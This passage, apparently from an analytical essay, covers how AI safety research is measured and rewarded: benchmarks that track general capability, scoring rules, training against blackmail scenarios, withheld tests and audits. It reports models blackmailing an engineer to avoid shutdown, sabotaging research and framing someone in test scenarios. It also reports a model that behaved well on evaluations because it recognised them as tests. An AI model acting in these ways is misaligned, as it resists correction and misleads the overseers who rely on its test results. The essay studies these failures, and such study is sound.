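| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

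Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general ability. Two of these, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, behaved much like additions to the study's 12 ability tests, which had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for when a company raises its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model, then presents the result as progress on safety.

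The scoring rule alone can decide whether a test measures safety. The Brier score, a common way to grade a model's confidence, is the sum of two parts. For a model that always gives the same confidence, it comes to

$$(\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2 + \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

and lower is better. Suppose a weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent. It scores 0.24. A stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives 99 per cent. It scores about 0.10 and wins, although only the weak model's confidence is accurate. Using just the first part would put the weak model ahead. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure built from the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

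A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. If bigger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues respond that, in that case, safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models grow. A test that graded models at random would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as they acknowledge.

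Later work found that safety benchmarks often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings from 56 benchmarks. Those testing the same ability mostly ranked models similarly, but those sharing a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often had correlations near or below zero. This may be because words like "bias" cover several different things, and the paper doesn't treat the low correlations as proof of bad design. Safety also depends on which harm one has in mind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

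Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked 18 models on three tests for AI agents, and each test gave a different order. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task a model completes. The score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so this small model's limited ability may have helped it. On R-Judge, where a model has to pick out dangerous records of agents' actions, Llama recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless.

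R-Judge's main score also rewards a model for labelling every record unsafe. About 53 per cent of the records are dangerous, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested on the benchmark. A developer who wants a good safety score can choose from several measures, and some are easy to raise without making a model safer.

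### Training on the dilemma and training on the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic published a demonstration in which AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas at work. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic then tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

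The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and reasons. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight.

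| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had drafted each one and then rewritten it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

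Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used such cases to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

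In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The team still used scores on the three scenarios to compare many versions of its data, so luck probably played some part in which one came out best. But a fall from 22 to 1 per cent is much too large to be luck alone, and the audit supports this conclusion. The experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

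Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed only that some training carries over. Lindsey gave poor generalisation as one reason Anthropic needs his team's work. He may well be right, but safety teams, like other teams, compete for staff and computing power.

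### What earns credit among safety researchers

The blackmail scenario shows how a striking demonstration can become a target for training. Within about a year of publishing it, Anthropic had trained two released models on similar cases. Nobody has documented that this helped anyone's career, and Kutasov and colleagues had a good reason to work on the problem because they saw it as a sign of a much broader failure. But a model that blackmails an engineer is easier to explain to a journalist or an executive than one that is slightly too kind about a business plan.

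A striking result can also arise by chance. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A team in a hurry could have stopped at seven models and published the apparent trade-off in good faith.

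Ren and colleagues suggest three ways in which ordinary capability research comes to count as safety research. First, people assume that work by a famous safety researcher or team must be about safety. Second, companies report safety scores to look responsible. Third, researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. The first and third concern careers, but the paper gives no data on grants or reputations. For the second, Ren and colleagues write that Google DeepMind has reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, even though the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability.

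Safety researchers at a company can also earn credit by getting their methods into its products. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Adoption is a better sign of usefulness than publication, since the company has to deal with the results. But colleagues will want evidence that a method works before they adopt it, and that evidence is easier to provide when the behaviour can be tested. This probably favours measurable problems even if nobody is thinking about promotion.

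### Should safety researchers start with what they can measure?

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that work on the most obvious problems can do harm. He argues that company leaders and policymakers will probably hold back a model with a problem they understand, such as a habit of blackmail, but may not hold back one whose problem is obscure or hard to grasp. Solving the obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Researchers and funders also tend to overlook obscure problems, so few people work on them. Dai thinks the most valuable work is making such problems understandable, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

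Several people who replied to the post doubted that leaders hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If companies release models despite obvious problems, fixing those problems makes the models safer without speeding anything up. The same person suggested that the more important problems may usually be the clearer ones, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers after the wrong questions. Another commenter went further than Dai and argued that solving obvious problems often makes the obscure ones worse, giving RLHF as the main example.

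Dai himself gives a counter-argument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. On this view, researchers can't tackle some obscure problems until they have solved a more obvious one, and learning to control today's chatbots was a necessary step towards controlling more capable systems. Dai would still ask whether some even less visible problems deserve the effort more.

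Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks in today's models. Without such a check, a team can spend years on an elegant method that turns out to be useless and may still earn credit for its papers.

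Both sides could be right about different researchers. A stand-in task protects a team from fooling itself, but not every problem has one. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift, towards work it expects to be useful within 6 to 18 months. As with Kitcher's chemists, the field may need some people to keep working on the less promising method, even though they will have little to show in a yearly review.

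### Withheld tests and separate audits

One remedy is to let researchers work to improve one safety score but judge them on another that they can't see. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this with AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce a fault, such as deception, in a small model. The study covered ten faults, each with three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The agents had no careers to advance, so this was a fairly pure case of working towards a score.

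For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its ordinary average is 60 per cent but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes half the gap on all three gets 50 per cent, so the agents had to improve the score on every benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability.

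Each fault had one further benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues used these hidden scores to choose which methods to test further, so the scores were no longer a fully independent check. They therefore ran a final audit with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations, and did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods improved behaviour in this audit in almost every case. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

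This is encouraging evidence that a score can be a useful target if it combines several tests and someone holds others back. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also worked on faults that already had good benchmarks, which Dai's obscure problems lack.

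Withholding the questions doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, DeepMind's Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour because it recognised them as tests. When interpretability researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time, according to Nanda and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling its tests. That training may have helped it recognise the tests, though it could also have learned to do so elsewhere.

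An audit can mislead even when the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 8 per cent of the others. The audit will find a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Auditors can sometimes catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, but Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He wants auditors to inspect the model's internal activity as well.

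The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* and in Chen and colleagues' study were separate from the training data, but they were largely automated, and people working with Anthropic ran both the training and the audits. A separate team would have an added incentive to find faults, because it could earn credit for finding ones that the training team would prefer not to have. But it would also be tempted to look for dramatic faults over common ones, and it would need protection from the company, which might otherwise stop hiring auditors who delay its releases. And if only audits that uncover a scandal advance a career, few good researchers will want to spend months carefully establishing that a model is fine.
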